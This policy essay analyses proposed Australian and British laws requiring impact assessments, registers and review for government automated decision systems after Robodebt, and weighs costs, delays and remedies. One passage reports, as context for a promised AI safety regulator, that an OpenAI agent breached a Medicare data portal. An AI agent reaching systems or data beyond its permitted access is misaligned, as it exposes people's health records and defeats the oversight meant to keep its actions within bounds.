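Chaney's Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026 puts the duty in a statute and applies it to rules-based systems as well as AI. OPAX's machine-written summary describes the bill as covering "significant automated administrative action" by federal bodies. The Ombudsman had preferred "action" to "decision" in the government's consultation. The bill would not give any agency a new power to automate, so each system would still need authority from another Act.

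The bill would require agencies to assess the risks before automating an action they take under these powers. It would prohibit unlawful automation and, with some exceptions, prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements. People would receive notice and a meaningful explanation. For high-risk systems, a human would have to be able to override the result. The bill would also create a public register and have the Commonwealth Ombudsman review and audit systems.

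The register would show how many agencies automate decisions, which nobody knows now. The Information Commissioner's office found 23 agencies with the authority to automate, but did not establish how many did. *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), a news summary on MP Kate Chaney's website, wrongly states that at least 23 agencies were using automated decisions.

In her March paper, Chaney proposed that high-risk uses include those that significantly affect someone's rights, such as cancelling a welfare payment, those that are very complex, and those with little human oversight. Agencies would publish each system's weights and pre-launch test results, with narrow exceptions for commercial secrets and for systems that people could game. An outside reviewer of a high-risk decision would be able to remake it by hand, which aged care reviewers cannot do. Some low-risk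 uses might carry no right of review, to avoid too many requests.

The ban on automating discretion would be only as strong as its exceptions allow. If it exempted any automation that another Act expressly permits, it would not cover the disability scheme's new powers. The risk assessment is also due before automation begins, so unless agencies had to repeat it, only an Ombudsman's audit could catch a system that a later change in the law had made unlawful, as happened with the job seeker cancellations.

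Chaney introduced the bill on 7 September 2026 and gave her second reading speech the same day. It was still before the House of Representatives in early November, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news agency's report from Australia. The government has a majority there and is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards. OPAX lists four of Chaney's earlier bills as removed from the Notice Paper, the House's list of pending business.

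The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports support from Council on the Ageing, an advocacy group for older Australians. Its chief executive, Patricia Sparrow, objected to agencies using automated systems now while "promising to work out the rules tomorrow". The Australian Federation of Disability Organisations was particularly concerned about the disability scheme.

### The government's own framework

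The government accepted the royal commission's Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 in 2023. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 until January 2025. The next public commitment came eighteen months later, in July 2026, when the government made a framework for automated decisions one of five AI safety priorities, with the Attorney-General in charge. iTnews quotes the framework's aim as ensuring "fair, accurate and transparent government decision-making". *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026) lists the framework alongside privacy and workplace safety.

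The government has not published a draft of the framework. In September a spokesperson for the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, said consultations were continuing so that it would be "appropriate, effective, and durable". On 5 November the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body, warned in its report *Computer Says No* that the government risked repeating Robodebt. The report's eight recommendations include compulsory audits, a public list of systems and an independent body with power to inspect and investigate them. The Attorney-General's Department had still not announced when a draft would appear.

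Later that month the government promised an AI safety regulator, after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes penalties for AI companies that breach security obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or are slow to report incidents. A regulator of AI developers would have no obvious role in checking a welfare department's own formula.

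Taking time over a general law has some merit, because it has to fit with the disability scheme's new powers, the social security legislation and the separate rules planned for employment services. But waiting also holds up other work, since the employment department postponed its Digital Protections Framework to match rules that still do not exist.

### The British bill

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced a similar bill, the *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*, in the UK House of Lords in September 2024. In its original form, it would have required public authorities in England and Wales to complete an impact assessment before deploying such a system. Ministers would have written the assessment questionnaire in regulations that both Houses had to approve. The assessment would have had to include outside scrutiny of the system's accuracy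 and a test for bias.

Several of its other ideas are worth adopting. It would have required systems that support a human decision to log whether the official followed the recommendation. It would have barred authorities from using a system if a contract or a supplier's intellectual property limited their ability to assess the results. It would also have given people access to an independent dispute resolution service.

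The bill's scope was less satisfactory because it exempted systems that "merely calculate and implement formulas", where the computer replaces a calculation that people would otherwise do by hand and fully understand. This would spare tax calculations from pointless paperwork, but Robodebt also used a formula that anyone could follow. A department could have argued that it was exempt, and a critic could have answered that officers used to calculate debts by a different method. Whether a future Robodebt is assessed should not depend on who wins that argument. A better test is whether the result can take something away from a person, however simple the arithmetic.

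The bill also covered only systems that authorities developed or procured at least six months after it became law. It gave an authority 30 days after the results to publish an assessment, so the authority could have launched a system before the public saw the assessment. The bill contained no penalty for skipping the assessment and gave no regulator the power to stop a system.

The Lords passed the bill on 7 February 2025, but it received only its formal first reading in the Commons, according to Westminster Brief's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*. A private member's bill falls if it has not finished its passage when the session ends. This one belonged to the 2024–26 session, and a new session had begun by 14 May 2026, since Parallel Parliament (2026) records the Railways Bill being numbered Bill 1 that day. The bill has therefore lapsed, and a supporter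 would have to start again.

### Every system or only high-risk ones

Suppose an agency has 50 automated systems and a full assessment takes 400 hours. Assessing them all would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for 12 people. If officials instead spent eight hours screening each system and found ten that needed a full assessment, the total would be 4,400 hours, or less than a year's work for three people. The agency would also be more likely to do ten assessments well than 50.

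The weakness of this approach is that agencies would choose their own labels, as American agencies do. Parliament can reduce the problem by listing decisions that always count as high-risk, such as refusing, reducing or cancelling a payment, recovering a debt, and setting a person's level of care. Officials could add to the list but not remove anything from it. Under this rule, all three Australian systems would have needed a full assessment.

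The number of people affected should count as well. A program that underpays 500,000 people by $10 a fortnight costs them $130 million a year, although no single case looks serious and few people would bother to complain.

The remaining systems should still appear on the public register, each with a sentence explaining why it needed no full assessment. This would take the agency very little work and would let outsiders challenge that classification.

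### Delay, cost, duplication and lawsuits

The first argument against a statutory duty is that it can make people wait longer for decisions. Suppose officers take three weeks to decide an application and a new program would take a day. If 10,000 people apply each month, delaying the program by three months for an assessment makes 30,000 people wait about 20 days longer. Someone without savings could miss a rent payment in that time.

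An agency can do much of the assessment during the design and testing it has to do anyway, so the extra delay may be much shorter than the assessment itself. Where the delay would still be long, the law can treat grants differently. After a flood, for example, an agency could start paying emergency grants by computer immediately and complete the assessment within 60 days, provided the program could not refuse anyone or recover money in the meantime. The law should also set a deadline for any outside reviewer.

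Software changes constantly, and a duty to reassess every change would discourage agencies from fixing errors. Rerunning the old test files should be enough for a routine update. A new purpose, a new source of data or a change in the law should require a fresh assessment.

At $100 an hour, a 400-hour assessment has a direct cost of $40,000. Finding an ordinary fault before launch costs less than finding everyone it affected years later, which is a fairer argument for spending the money than a comparison with Robodebt. The government lost about $565 million on Robodebt before the second settlement, enough for roughly 14,000 assessments, but most assessments would not prevent a failure of that kind, and officials had ignored the warnings about Robodebt.

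Duplication is a more serious complaint. An Australian agency could soon have to produce a privacy impact assessment, an assessment under the AI policy and a new statutory assessment for the same system. Staff who fill in three forms about the same data will probably copy answers from one to another. The British government raised this objection to Clement-Jones's bill. Computer Weekly's *Lords debate government approach to automated decision-making* reports that the government had "reservations" because its data reforms and its transparency standard already covered the issues the bill addressed.

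Existing rules cover only part of what an impact assessment should examine. Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* reports that the minister described the standard as a way for public bodies to share how and why they use algorithmic tools. Publishing a description is useful, but it does not show that anybody tested the tool. The data reforms made it easier to automate decisions. Privacy assessments also leave a gap, since an assessor could have approved Robodebt's handling of tax records without asking whether average income proved a debt. The sensible remedy is a single file in which officials describe the system once and then answer the questions on privacy, legality, accuracy and review. A good assessment under the AI policy should count towards the new duty.

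If people can sue over an assessment, an agency may write 300 pages so that nobody can accuse it of leaving something out, and opponents of a policy may challenge the assessment because they cannot challenge the policy itself. American environmental law has this problem, although the threat of lawsuits also gave specialists their influence over projects.

Courts can enforce the duty by checking whether the agency published an assessment, answered the required questions and consulted people, without deciding whether its forecasts were right. A campaign group would have perhaps 60 days after publication to object. Because people rarely notice a system before it affects them, anyone it later harmed could raise the missing assessment in their own case.

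### Who can stop a system

An agency should write the assessment, because it knows its own work best and has to live with the system afterwards. It should not be the only judge of the result, because agencies have been poor at refusing their own projects. Most proposals for an outside check go no further than auditing. Chaney's bill would give the Ombudsman review and audit functions, and the Centre for Public Integrity wants a body that can inspect and investigate. Bateman (2021), in *Explanatory Memorandum*, a commentary on a model law he wrote at the Australian National University, places auditing and risk management before an agency registers an algorithmic system. Registration could become a gate if agencies could not use unregistered systems.

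A power to refuse has drawbacks beyond making reviewers too cautious. An unelected body could hold up a measure that voters chose. And if the Ombudsman approved a system, a person harmed by it would have to complain to the same office that approved it.

A limited power would avoid most of this. For systems that can take something away from people, a body separate from the Ombudsman could have 30 days to read the assessment and the legal advice. It could pause the launch if a required answer was missing or the legal basis looked doubtful, and a minister could override the pause by giving reasons to Parliament. Under this rule, a minister who wanted to override a pause on Robodebt in 2015 would have had to defend income averaging to Parliament.

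The reviewer would need evidence beyond what the agency tells it, as the Ombudsman learned with Robodebt. iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* describes a proposal to give the Ombudsman's investigators remote access to agencies' records. The body with the power to pause a system should have the same access, and staff who can understand both legislation and technical specifications.

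### If an agency skips the assessment

The strength of a duty to carry out an impact assessment depends on what happens when an agency ignores it. In Australia, breaching a statutory requirement does not automatically make a decision invalid. In Project Blue Sky v Australian Broadcasting Authority (1998), the High Court asked whether Parliament had meant a breach to have that effect. It found that a broadcasting standard was unlawful but still valid, partly because of the inconvenience to people who had relied on it. If an Act requires an assessment but doesn't specify the consequences of skipping it, a court may well reach the same result. A person challenging an automated debt decision could then obtain a declaration that the agency broke the law and still owe the debt.

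Making every decision void if it was made without an assessment would put correct payments in doubt, as the French rule on notice could. The Act should therefore let only people who lost something by a decision have it set aside. An agency that had skipped the assessment and refused 100,000 people might then have to decide their cases again by hand. At 20 minutes each, this would take about 33,000 hours, far more than the assessment would have taken.

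It is better to stop an unassessed system before it does much harm. A court could order the agency to stop using the system, but someone would have to bring the case and pay for it. The Act could also allow the system to grant benefits, but not to refuse, reduce, cancel or recover them, until the agency publishes an assessment. A welfare recipient could then challenge a debt notice by pointing out that no assessment had been published, without having to prove that the calculation was wrong.

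Fines are less useful against government because one part of government would be paying another, although the new privacy disclosure duty carries civil penalties. Disciplining a named official may have more effect, if that official had the authority to stop the system's launch.

An audit finding is the mildest consequence and the easiest to obtain, because an auditor does not need a complaint to start. The Ombudsman can report to ministers and Parliament but cannot make a department act. When he called for an aged care override, the health department only noted it. Audits are still the best way to find a missing assessment, so an audit finding should trigger the Act's ban on refusing, reducing, cancelling or recovering payments. If the Ombudsman reports that a system has no assessment, the ban should take effect within days unless the agency publishes one.
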